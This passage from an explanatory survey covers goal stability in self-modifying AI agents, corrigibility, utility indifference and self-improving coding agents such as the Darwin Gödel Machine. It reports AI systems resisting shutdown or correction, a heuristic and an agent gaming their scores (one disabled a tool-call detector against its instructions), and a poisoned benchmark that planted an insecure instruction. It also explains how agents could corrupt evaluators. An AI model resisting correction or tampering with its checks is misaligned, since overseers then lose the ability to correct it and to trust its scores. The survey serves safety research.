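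*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the third case. Suppose an agent wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward. Its present utility function assigns 10 to cooperation without giving the reward, 7 to cooperation with the reward and 2 to no cooperation. Once Alice has cooperated, the agent would do better to keep the reward. Alice knows this, so she refuses and the agent gets 2. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to penalize breaking promises heavily, Alice cooperates and the agent gets 7.

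The agent in this example judges the future by its present utility function, foresees everything correctly and still changes its goal. The change also breaks the stability condition. After Alice has cooperated, the successor pays her and ends with 7, while the first policy would have kept the reward and ended with 10. Miller and colleagues do not expect such changes from an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, but they think agents under intense competition might give up nearly all of their original goals this way.

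The theorem also covers only edits that the agent itself makes. Hibbard likewise excludes an environment that can read or write the agent's program. The theorem further assumes that u₁ expresses what the designer meant. If u₁ depends on a number that arrives as an input, a realistic agent may still tamper with that number.

### The objection from correction

The last of these assumptions leads to the main objection. Suppose the designer wanted the chess agent to win games but wrote a function that rewards captured pieces. By this function, the agent's present play is worth 6, while a corrected successor that plays to win would score only 3. The agent therefore prefers to stay as it is, just as it preferred 6 to 1.5 when it rejected "return 1". Its value function cannot distinguish repair from sabotage, because both produce a successor that serves u₁ less well. If locking the designer out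 would lower its score by less than 3, the agent gains by doing so.

Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) considers a chess robot whose utility function someone tries to extend to checkers. Even this mild change would reduce the time the robot spends on chess. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues accept that realistic agents are not corrigible. They add that a realistic agent may also delete its own exploration routine, because occasionally trying a random move to test its model of the world will usually lower its expected utility.

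Researchers still disagree about how general the problem is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Under the theorem's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably act to prevent the pressing. Most of these assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. Another is that the agent cares only about what results from its actions, and not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad notes that some natural replies deny this assumption.

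Thorstad also argues that an agent may have many goals. Survival may help with one of them but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so we can't conclude that the agent would resist shutdown without further premises about its goals and their weights. This is correct, and it applies to changes of goal too. An agent that put enough weight on its designers' wishes would accept the repair. But the designers would have to get that part of u₁ right at the first attempt, and the objection is about what happens when they get u₁ wrong.

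Experiments on language models are only loosely relevant to this question. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance. The models may only have been trying to finish the task, so these results don't show that they protect a utility function in the way the theorems describe.

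### First reply: make the agent uncertain about its goal

Daniel Dewey proposed one answer in *Learning What to Value* (2011). The designer gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for assigning each a probability in the light of the agent's history. The value of a future history h is then

Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h),

the average over all the functions U in the pool, weighted by how probable each would be after h.

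Suppose the chess agent gives equal probability to two goals, winning games and teaching a beginner. Playing for the right goal is worth 6, and playing for the other is worth 2. Without more information, either style of play has an expected value of 4. If the agent can ask the designer which goal is right and act on the answer, the expected value rises to 6. Correction is therefore useful evidence, and the agent would lose 2 in expected value by deleting the code that receives it.

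This reply is compatible with the stability theorem because the weighted average is a fixed function of the history. The agent updates its estimate of its goal without changing the rule that assigns values to histories. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead replaced u₁ with a new function, a realistic agent would want to turn itself into a non-learning agent. For example, an agent that currently wants only to win, and knows that the designer may soon tell it to teach, compares 6 with 2 and stops taking instructions from the designer.

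The drawback is that the agent may try to influence what it learns. Dewey's formula weights each future by the probabilities that would hold in that future. If the pool includes a function that gives every move a 1, and the agent can talk the designer into endorsing it, the agent expects 10 instead of 6. The "return 1" problem then recurs through the designer's answers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) sets out conditions under which this problem arises. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that agents that accept corrective feedback have an incentive to manipulate people into removing barriers to a higher score.

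*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. People check 1% of its decisions and penalise mistakes. The robot earns about 0.5 per customer if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough, and about 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Wristbands are riggable, and so is a designer's opinion if the agent can talk to the designer.

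The agent's cooperation also depends on its opinion of the person correcting it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes agents that learn their reward function from a human expert and treat an attempt to shut them down as evidence that being off is better. If such an agent thinks the human is likely to choose badly, it may ignore the command.

### Second reply: pay the agent for the change

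Utility indifference leaves the agent sure of its goal but stops it from caring whether the goal changes. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with an AI system wired to explosives. If the system valued being blown up exactly as much as continuing to run, it would have no reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong showed how to arrange this by adding a constant to the utility of one outcome, even if nobody understands the rest of the utility function.

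*indifference utility functions* adapts the idea to a change of goal from u to v. Let I be 1 if someone presses the button and the change goes through, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises

(1 − I) · u + I · (v + C),

where C = E(u | pressed, no change) − E(v | pressed, change).

The designer leaves a tiny chance that a pressed button does nothing, so that the first expectation is defined. If the chess agent expects 6 from continuing under u and 4 from acting under v after the change, C is 2. The change is then worth 4 + 2 = 6, the same as no change, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a version of this result for a switch at a fixed time. The agent acts optimally for the old reward before the switch, ignoring the new one, and optimally for the new reward afterwards.

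The reward an agent receives for shutting down must cover everything it could gain by avoiding the shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which this reward equals the value the agent would expect once it has reached the state with the button. If the agent expects 6 there but 6.5 on a route that never passes the button, it takes that route. The paper suggests setting the reward to the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is 6.5 in this example.

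Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep the corrective reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward, so the realistic agent again faces a tie. They suggest making the corrective reward slightly larger than indifference requires. With C = 6 − 0.99 × 4 = 2.04, the switch is worth 6.04, and the agent would lose expected reward by deleting the correction. This works if the switch happens at a fixed time. If the switch depended on a button, the extra 0.04 would give the agent a reason to press the button.

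For the same reason, the agent doesn't prepare for correction. A comment quoted in *double indifference is better indifference* explains the method with a coin that lands heads once in a billion flips. After someone presses the button, the change goes ahead unless the coin lands heads, and the agent always plans as if the coin will land heads. Such an agent sees no use in a working button. If it writes a faster successor, it may leave out the code that responds to the button, because that code does nothing in the future it plans for. *Human Control* (2023) confirms that indifferent agents may build subagents that resist correction. It proves that indifference works if, among other conditions, the agent's best plan for a future without a shutdown request already leaves it able to obey one.

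The payment also depends on an estimate, which gives the agent a motive to corrupt the estimator. If the chess agent could make its estimator output 60 for the old goal instead of 6, C would rise from 2 to 56. Armstrong warned in 2010 that a self-improving system might undermine indifference in other ways, such as by raising the utility of defecting in situations the payment doesn't cover.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* poses the problem of designing a switch that the agent doesn't want to press or block, but does want to preserve when it rewrites itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the *Corrigibility* paper, reported that no proposal had yet met all the authors' requirements for a shutdown button. Thorstad argues that later solutions greatly reduce performance.

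*Proper value learning through indifference* combines the two replies. Each time the agent learns something that changes its utility function, it receives a constant that cancels the expected effect of the change. The agent then gains nothing by talking the designer into "every move is worth 1", because the constant takes away the extra value. But the constant also cancels the benefit of an honest answer, so the chess agent that expected 4 without the designer's advice and 6 with it would now expect 4 either way and have no reason to ask.

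## The view that tested results can stand in for proof

A Gödel machine needs a proof about its successor, and a realistic agent needs an accurate prediction of what its successor will do. For a large program, it may be impossible to get either. Engineers usually run the new version instead and measure how well it does. Builders of self-improving systems have done this since the 1980s, and one of the earliest builders found that a program can get a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

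### EURISKO's protected code

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO was a program that looked for new ideas in areas such as mathematics and the design of fleets for a space-battle game. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could inspect, change and create heuristics. Each heuristic had a number called its worth, which rose when the heuristic helped produce something valuable. EURISKO gave more attention to heuristics with high worth.

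In a 1983 paper, Lenat reported that one of the first heuristics EURISKO created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. It took him some time to see that the heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristic had changed the records used to award worth, while the rule for awarding it stayed the same.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could reach all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Another problem was a new heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as terrible and directed EURISKO to delete them. By luck, that heuristic was among the first EURISKO deleted.

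### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm in the 1990s. It keeps a self-modification only as long as reward has come in faster since the change than before it. The agent has a single life, so it can't try the old and new versions under the same conditions. The algorithm compares different stretches of that life instead:

1. At a checkpoint, the algorithm records the time and the total reward so far on a stack, a list that gives back its latest entry first.
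2. The agent then modifies its policy, and the algorithm saves the old version of every part that changes.
3. At the next checkpoint, the algorithm works out the average reward per step since the start of the agent's life and since each earlier checkpoint on the stack.
4. If these averages rise from the earliest starting point to the latest, all the changes stay.
5. If they don't, the algorithm undoes the changes made since the latest checkpoint on the stack, removes that checkpoint and goes back to step 3.

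Let R(t) be the total reward by step t, and let v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ be the checkpoints on the stack. The changes stay if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < … < (R(t) − R(vₙ))/(t − vₙ).

The steps that the agent spends on modifying itself count towards t, so learning has to pay for its own time.

Suppose a chess program has earned 100 units of reward by step 1,000, an average of 0.10 per step. It has two checkpoints on the stack, one at step 600, when its total was 48, and one at step 900, when its total was 90. The averages since then are

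(100 − 48)/(1,000 − 600) = 0.13 and (100 − 90)/(1,000 − 900) = 0.10.

The sequence 0.10, 0.13, 0.10 doesn't keep rising, so the algorithm undoes the changes from step 900. The remaining sequence, 0.10 and 0.13, rises, so the algorithm keeps the changes from step 600.

This rule guarantees that each surviving set of changes began a period of faster reward, but not that the changes caused the improvement. Suppose the program now meets stronger opponents and earns only 10 more units by step 1,500. Its average since step 600 falls to 62/900, or 0.069, below its lifetime average of 110/1,500, or 0.073. The algorithm therefore undoes the changes from step 600 as well, even if the old policy would have done worse against these opponents. Similarly, weaker opponents could make a harmful change look successful.

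The comparison also depends on accurate records. If the program could write to the stack, it could replace the 90 at step 900 with 80. The average since then would appear to be 0.20, and the algorithm would keep the change. The algorithm therefore has to prevent the policy from altering the stack or the reward total.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested self-modifications on coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which supplies the model's instructions, tools and working procedure. The system edits this code and leaves the model alone. It starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

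1. The system picks one or more parents from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks. If the child can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest children go on to another 140.
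5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

and the chance of picking an agent is proportional to its weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The search therefore keeps returning to neglected agents, including weak ones. This helped on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, where the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored below their own parents.

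Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench climbed from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the starting agent solved 14.2% of the tasks and the best later one 30.7%. These results are from 2025, and the models used were not the strongest even then. The changes were the kind a human engineer might make, such as adding tools to view and replace part of a file, and having a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

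The archive and the self-editing both seem to matter. The system reached 23.0% on SWE-bench when it kept only the latest working agent, 39.0% when the original agent made all the edits, and 39.7% when the best agent so far was always the parent. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, which limits how often anyone can repeat these comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues ran the system three times on Polyglot and got similar results each time.

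The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, while the original agent scored 19.0%. With the same model, the best agent from the Polyglot run scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6% for the original. Most of that run's gains with o3-mini, the model used in its tests, did not carry over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already better at the exercises.

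The agents could not edit the language model, the benchmark, the rules of the archive or how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues left making the search procedure editable to future work. They also assumed that an agent that scores better on coding tasks will be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is also a coding task.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with a different goal. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind these agents, had a very long input, it sometimes made up tool use, writing a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a short account by the developers, describes a fake log showing that all unit tests had passed. The log became part of the agent's later input, and the agent then treated its code as tested.

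To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record of every real call. The model could see these records, so when it invented a call it might copy the markers too. A separate function searched the model's own text for markers, since any found there meant the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding detected inventions, and up to 2 if it also used tools whenever it called the model.

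In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried removing invented results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from the records, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none, whether or not the model was still inventing tool calls.

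The researchers had hidden the detection function from the agents during self-modification. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the function was visible, so hiding it reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. The function's result depended on markers that came from the agent's own code. The agent corrupted this evidence before it reached the evaluator, whereas the agent in the earlier chess judge example corrupted a correct score after the evaluator had produced it. Sakana AI reports that people caught the change because the archive keeps a record of every modification.

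### Letting agents edit the improvement procedure

Some systems go further and let an agent edit its own procedure for making changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives two examples, Hyperagents and the earlier Gödel Agent, and credits them with gains in more than one field. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, explain that the meta-agent in Hyperagents can modify both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of improvement.

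In one experiment, Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark that guides Hyperagents by adding tasks that involved self-signed security certificates, which a program would normally refuse when it connects to a website. The meta-agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later agents inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The instruction probably persisted because the clean benchmark gave no credit for checking certificates, so removing the instruction would not have raised the system's scores.

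Pu and colleagues add that if an improvement procedure can also revise the evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the criteria have changed. The fixed labels in the Red Queen Gödel Machine limit this risk. Such a system can change much of how it searches for improvements, but it still needs a stable standard to judge them by.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes with no theorem about its results, and its central assumption may be wrong, since an agent that codes well may still produce poor successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well the scores that guided two earlier systems predicted the success of an agent's descendants. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44. They propose scoring an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

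score(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade.

The correlation with this score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

Suppose chess program A wins 6 of 10 test games, but its two children win only 2 of 10 each. Program B wins 4 of 10, and its two children win 6 and 7. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has won 10 of 30 games, for a score of 0.33, and B's has won 17 of 30, for a score of 0.57. A system that scored each program only on its own games would rank A higher as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher.

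The system doesn't reject any child for a low score. To choose the next parent, it draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that the clade's results make plausible, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it can still be chosen. The system uses each agent's own results in the same way to decide which agent to test next.

The system comes closest to applying an acceptance rule at the end, when it has to return one agent. It chooses the agent with the highest cautious estimate, which is a low percentile of the agent's plausible success rates. With the 5th percentile, an agent that passed 3 of 3 tests gets about 0.47 and one that passed 40 of 50 gets about 0.69, so the system would return the second agent despite the first one's perfect record.

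The theorem concerns an ideal version of the clade score, which is the expected performance of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. Wang and colleagues prove that access to the true value of this score would be enough to implement a Gödel machine. Such a system could compare the expected results of making a modification and not making it, as the target theorem requires, without needing a proof searcher.

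The result applies to a simpler setting than the original Gödel machine's. Only the final agent's performance counts, each modification uses exactly one unit of a fixed budget, and proofs use none of it. The result also assumes that tests are repeatable, meaning that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before it. An agent that affected later tests by tampering with the test environment would violate this assumption.

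The theorem also doesn't cover the score the system uses, which is an estimate. The true score depends on the best future descendant, while the estimate averages the results of existing descendants. The high correlations are evidence that the estimate is useful, but don't guarantee it.

### A budget for mistaken changes

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepts a candidate version of itself only if fresh tests show that the candidate has higher utility than the current version. Wu and colleagues define utility as the expected score on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. The system draws the fresh tests only after it has settled on a candidate. Earlier tests don't count because they may have influenced the choice.

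One way to run the test is as a series of bets. The current chess program and a candidate play from the same starting positions against the same opponent. Each position scores +1 if only the candidate wins from it, −1 if only the current program wins, and 0 otherwise. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets half of the running total on the candidate each time. A score of +1 multiplies the total by 1.5, and a score of −1 halves it.

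If the candidate is no better than the present program, the gambler's total is not expected to grow, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the total after every game and accept the candidate as soon as the total reaches 1/α, with at most an α risk of error. For α = 0.025, the total must reach 40, which takes ten results of +1 in a row.

Each test carries some risk, and a system that tests enough useless candidates will eventually accept one. Wu and colleagues therefore fix a total budget δ for the system's whole life and give the kth test the share

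αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)).

These shares never add up to more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 0.025 and the tenth gets about 0.00045. The gambler would need 19 results of +1 in a row to pass the tenth test. A failed test also uses up its share, since otherwise a system could keep trying until it passed by chance.

The main theorem states that the probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ. This bound holds however cleverly or adaptively the system chooses its candidates, as long as each test is valid for the candidate under test. The theorem explicitly assumes that the scoring code, the access to test data, the acceptance test and the record of the budget form a protected layer that candidates can neither rewrite nor bypass. If someone changes the utility or this layer, the old guarantee doesn't cover the change.

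One experiment tested this protection on a program for numerical integration, for which the researchers knew the exact utility of every setting. The system adjusted the program in 2,000 trials of 40 rounds each. A version that accepted changes after a quick screening made at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of trials. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and ended with slightly higher utility, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler system that allowed a 5% risk of error on every test, with no limit on the total risk, also made no such changes and needed fewer comparisons.

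In simulations with noisier results, the overall budget reduced the share of trials with at least one mistake to between 0.15% and 0.20%, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the simpler system. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes that made no difference, and the stricter system finished with lower utility in all four settings because it rejected more real improvements.

The tests also get stricter over time. In the simulations' model, a test with up to 512 comparisons and a risk of 0.05 detects a modest improvement about 29% of the time. At the smaller risk allowed for the tenth attempt, it detects the same improvement less than 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite. To keep improving, the system would have to collect more evidence as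 it goes on.

### Gains that outweigh possible losses

A change made in response to failures may spoil something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this risk. An agent's harness is the code, instructions and tools around its language model, the same part that the Darwin Gödel Machine edits. The theory separates the effect of a change into two quantities:

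- L is the average gain on tasks that the agent now fails, multiplied by the failure rate Z.
- D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks where the agent now succeeds.

The overall gain is at least L − (1 − Z)D. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, so Z is 0.4, and a change raises its expected reward on those tasks by 0.25 on average. L is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If D is 0.05, losses on the other tasks can reduce the overall gain by at most 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so the gain is at least 0.07.

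In practice the system has only estimates from a sample. Its "Two-Gate" rule accepts a change if the estimate of L is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of D is at most a threshold d, and

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(d + ε_D) > 0.

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and the ε terms are limits on the sampling errors. With τ = 0.10, d = 0.05 and errors of 0.02 for L, 0.05 for D and 0.01 for Z, the guaranteed gain is

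0.10 − 0.02 − 0.61 × 0.10 = 0.019.

Sampling error has removed almost three quarters of the original 0.07. By the theory's formula, estimating the failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 independent tasks.

Cai and colleagues prove that the probability of accepting a change whose true gain is below Δ stays within a limit set in advance. With high probability, the guaranteed gains also add up over a whole run. The theorems assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the tasks users bring don't depend on which agent serves them.

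The analysis also covers a reward function that is slightly wrong. If it never differs from the designer's true utility by more than ε for any output on any task, a measured gain of γ means a true gain of at least γ − 2ε. In the example, an error of 0.01 would cancel the guarantee of 0.019. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible output, including any that a later agent finds by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

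The rule also limits how high performance can go, because it treats every change on successful tasks as a possible loss. Near the maximum, the remaining gains are too small to outweigh the allowance for these losses. An alternative rule counts only measured losses and can exceed this limit. But Cai and colleagues prove that, whichever rule is used, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

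In an experiment on data-science problems, three methods produced 288 candidate changes, of which only two passed the original validation on 48 tasks. When the researchers evaluated the candidates again on separate tasks, the estimated gain and stability met the targets for 26% to 39% of them, depending on the method. Many of the rejected changes may have been real improvements that the system had too little evidence to accept.

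### What a test can certify

Selection can inflate a score even if no agent cheats. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, while on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting scores are almost the same, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy, and the search probably favoured agents that happened to suit them. Fresh tests correct for this. In an image-recognition experiment by Wu and colleagues, a candidate that had looked 0.43 percentage points better during development was 0.02 points worse on fresh draws, and the system rejected it.

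New tests can't reveal a fault that the score doesn't measure. The agents that skipped certificate checks could do well on any number of new tasks if none of those tasks depended on security. Passing a test shows, at most, a better score on tasks like those in the sample.

Test results are evidence of improvement only if the evaluator remains intact. Suppose a new version of a chess program wins 80 of 100 test games, where the old version won 60. This is good evidence that the new version does better against that opponent. But if the new version can write to the table of results, the 80 wins are no longer evidence that it plays better, and playing another 1,000 games wouldn't help because the program could alter those results too. Testing can't establish that the agent is unable to tamper with the evaluator, so the designer has to ensure this when building the system.

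## The view that some part must stay out of the agent's reach

The last of the four views is that a designer should put some part of the evaluator beyond the agent's reach, because if an agent can change everything about itself, nothing dependable remains to judge the changes by. Similarly, a table of test results is evidence only while the program under test cannot write to it. EURISKO's protected code and the protected layer of the Statistical Gödel Machine are both examples of this approach. The view also rests on a logical argument that applies to any system that judges its own changes.

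### The evaluative lock

Suppose a chess program modifies itself and keeps changes that help it win more games. It now considers a new criterion, which would keep changes that help it win faster. If it decides by counting wins, it is judging the new criterion by the old one. If it decides by another standard, such as how much spectators enjoy the games, someone has to explain where that standard came from and how it relates to counting wins. The program could also judge the new criterion by that same new criterion, but a criterion that returns 1 for every change would pass that test too.

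In each case, some criterion stays fixed while the program decides. Koch uses the term "evaluative lock" for the difficulty that arises when the standard for judging changes is itself the thing to be changed, so the judgment has to come from the old standard or from somewhere else. The general principle, "local evaluative closure", is that whenever a system selects a change in a determinate way, some criteria and conditions stay stable enough throughout that judgment. For example, if the chess program's scorer changed between the old version's games and the new version's, nobody could compare the two totals.

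The principle is hard to deny, partly because it is close to a definition of judging. It covers only changes that a system selects, so it doesn't apply when a faulty instruction overwrites the scorer. Koch describes three ways a criterion can change. The environment can alter it without any decision. An agent can commit itself to an experience that will change its preferences in ways it can't predict, as in the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. An artificial system can also try out some changes on a copy of itself and judge the results by its old criterion. Any verdict on the change still depends on whether one applies the criterion from before, during or after it.

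Trying a change on a copy is the most cautious of these routes, but it also has risks. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that an agent that edits itself in place may be unable to undo the change. An agent that builds a successor keeps its original version, but it may be unable to stop a successor that is both flawed and powerful.

### Still during the judgment, or still forever

The argument shows that every judgment needs a fixed criterion, but not that the same criterion must stay fixed for every judgment. A designer would need the stronger claim to justify protecting a part permanently. Koch explicitly says that the criterion in use at one time can later become a target of change.

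Large changes can accumulate if the program compares each new scorer with the current one rather than the original. Suppose the chess program may replace its scorer whenever the new scorer agrees with the current one on at least 95 of 100 stored games. The current scorer doesn't change during a comparison, so each judgment satisfies Koch's principle. But each replacement can reverse the verdicts on another five games, so after 20 replacements the scorer may disagree with the original on all 100. If the program compared every candidate with the original scorer instead, the two could never disagree on more than five games.

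Temporary stability therefore makes a judgment meaningful but does not preserve a goal over many judgments. A permanent reference point, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed, held-out labels, can preserve the goal. A Gödel machine instead relies on its first proof, which has to cover the effects of every later change, including a long series of small ones.

### An algebra of fixed parts

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) states the argument mathematically. It starts from a claim as modest as Koch's, that the part of a system that does the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change".

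Perrier represents each possible state of a system by a coordinate axis, so that anything that acts on the states is a matrix. Three of these matrices, or operators, matter:

- The update, U, changes the system.
- Discrimination, D, applies the tests by which the system tells its own features apart. In an agent, these include its evaluator.
- Self-representation, R, produces the system's description of itself.

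The product UD means "apply D, then U". U and D commute if the order makes no difference, which means that their commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero.

A projector, Π, is an operator that has the same effect whether applied once or twice, so Π² = Π. It can represent a property by keeping the states with that property and sending the others to zero. If Π commutes with the update U, then U never takes a state with the property to one without it, or the reverse. Perrier calls any operator that commutes with U a "supplement", the philosopher Jacques Derrida's term for something outside a thing that also makes it what it is. A projector that commutes with U is a "unifying supplement", unless it trivially keeps everything or nothing. A unifying supplement represents the stable structure that lets the system count as the same system after an update.

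A system has "unconditional identity" if a single nontrivial projector commutes with U, D and R. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning it depends on which of the three operators an observer chooses to treat as preserving the system.

### The smallest case

Let a chess program have two states. In state 1 its scorer counts only wins, and in state 2 it counts every game as a win. The update swaps the two states, and D tests for state 1:

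```
U = | 0  1 |        D = | 1  0 |
    | 1  0 |            | 0  0 |
```

The order matters. Starting from state 1, applying D and then U gives state 2. Applying U and then D gives zero, because the program is no longer in state 1. The commutator is

```
UD - DU = | 0  -1 |
          | 1   0 |
```

A projector Π with rows (a, b) and (c, d) commutes with D only if b = c = 0, and then commutes with U only if a = d. Π is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and since Π² = Π, the multiple must be 0 or 1. So no nontrivial projector commutes with both U and D.

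If we add a third state in which the program is off, and U leaves that state unchanged, D becomes diag(1, 0, 0), the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The projector diag(1, 1, 0) commutes with D because both are diagonal. It also commutes with U, which only moves states 1 and 2 into each other. So both operators preserve a nontrivial structure, the property of being switched on. But a common invariant doesn't by itself preserve the goal, since U still turns a scorer that counts wins into one that counts everything.

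A guarantee about the goal needs a projector that represents the goal. In this example that projector is D, which doesn't commute with U. But keeping a good scorer requires only the one-way condition UD = DUD. Commuting is too strict because it also requires that a bad scorer never become good. It would rule out an update that leaves a good scorer alone and repairs a bad one, sending states 1 and 2 both to state 1. This repair satisfies the one-way condition, which the swap violates.

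### When self-description depends on the tests

Perrier's main theorem, the propagation theorem, concerns a system that describes itself by means of its own tests. Suppose R is a combination of sums and products of D with operators that commute with U. Then

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …,

where the As and Bs depend on how R is put together. The proof uses a rule like the product rule in calculus, [U, YZ] = [U, Y]Z + Y[U, Z]. If R = D², for instance, then [U, R] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]. Every term contains [U, D], so if the update disturbs the tests, it generally disturbs the self-description too.

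The exceptions are cases where the terms cancel. In the two-state program, UDU is a test for state 2, and R = D + UDU is the identity matrix, which commutes with every matrix. As a test, R accepts both states, so the update cannot change its result, but it no longer distinguishes the good scorer from the bad one.

Perrier applies the theorem to "class A" systems, whose updates may alter their tests and whose self-descriptions rely on those tests, and concludes that their identity is supplemental. The three-state program is a counterexample, showing that this does not always hold. If R = D, its update and its tests don't commute, but diag(1, 1, 0) commutes with all three operators, so the program has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition. Perrier allows elsewhere that such projectors can exist, and adds that they must also commute with [U, D]. This condition excludes nothing, because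 any projector that commutes with U and D also commutes with UD − DU.

A further result compares a system that describes itself and then updates with one that updates and then describes itself. The two outcomes differ by the commutator [U, R], and Perrier takes this to show that the self-description cannot stay stable. That is true, but an unstable description may still be accurate, since it should change when the system changes. After the swap, for example, the two-state program's test for state 1 correctly gives zero.

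Perrier also presents class A as the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") at the scale of a whole system. The comparison is looser than the algebra makes it look, because the problem in Perrier's treatment of the liar arises when two operators commute, while in class A it arises when they don't.

Perrier argues that a superintelligent system would belong to class A because maximal adaptivity requires that no component, including the evaluators, be permanently fixed. But the definition of class A requires only that updates *may* alter the tests, while the theorem applies to updates that do alter them. A realistic agent can replace its utility function at any step but generally has reason not to, so the ability to rewrite an evaluator doesn't determine whether the agent's goal is stable.

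### Does a Gödel machine have a fixed part?

Schmidhuber appears to reject the whole view. He says the optimality theorem for the Gödel machine depends on there being "no unmodifiable software at all". Perrier, however, classes the machine as a design with a fixed structure because it "fixes its proof-of-benefit background", the material it uses to prove that a rewrite is beneficial.

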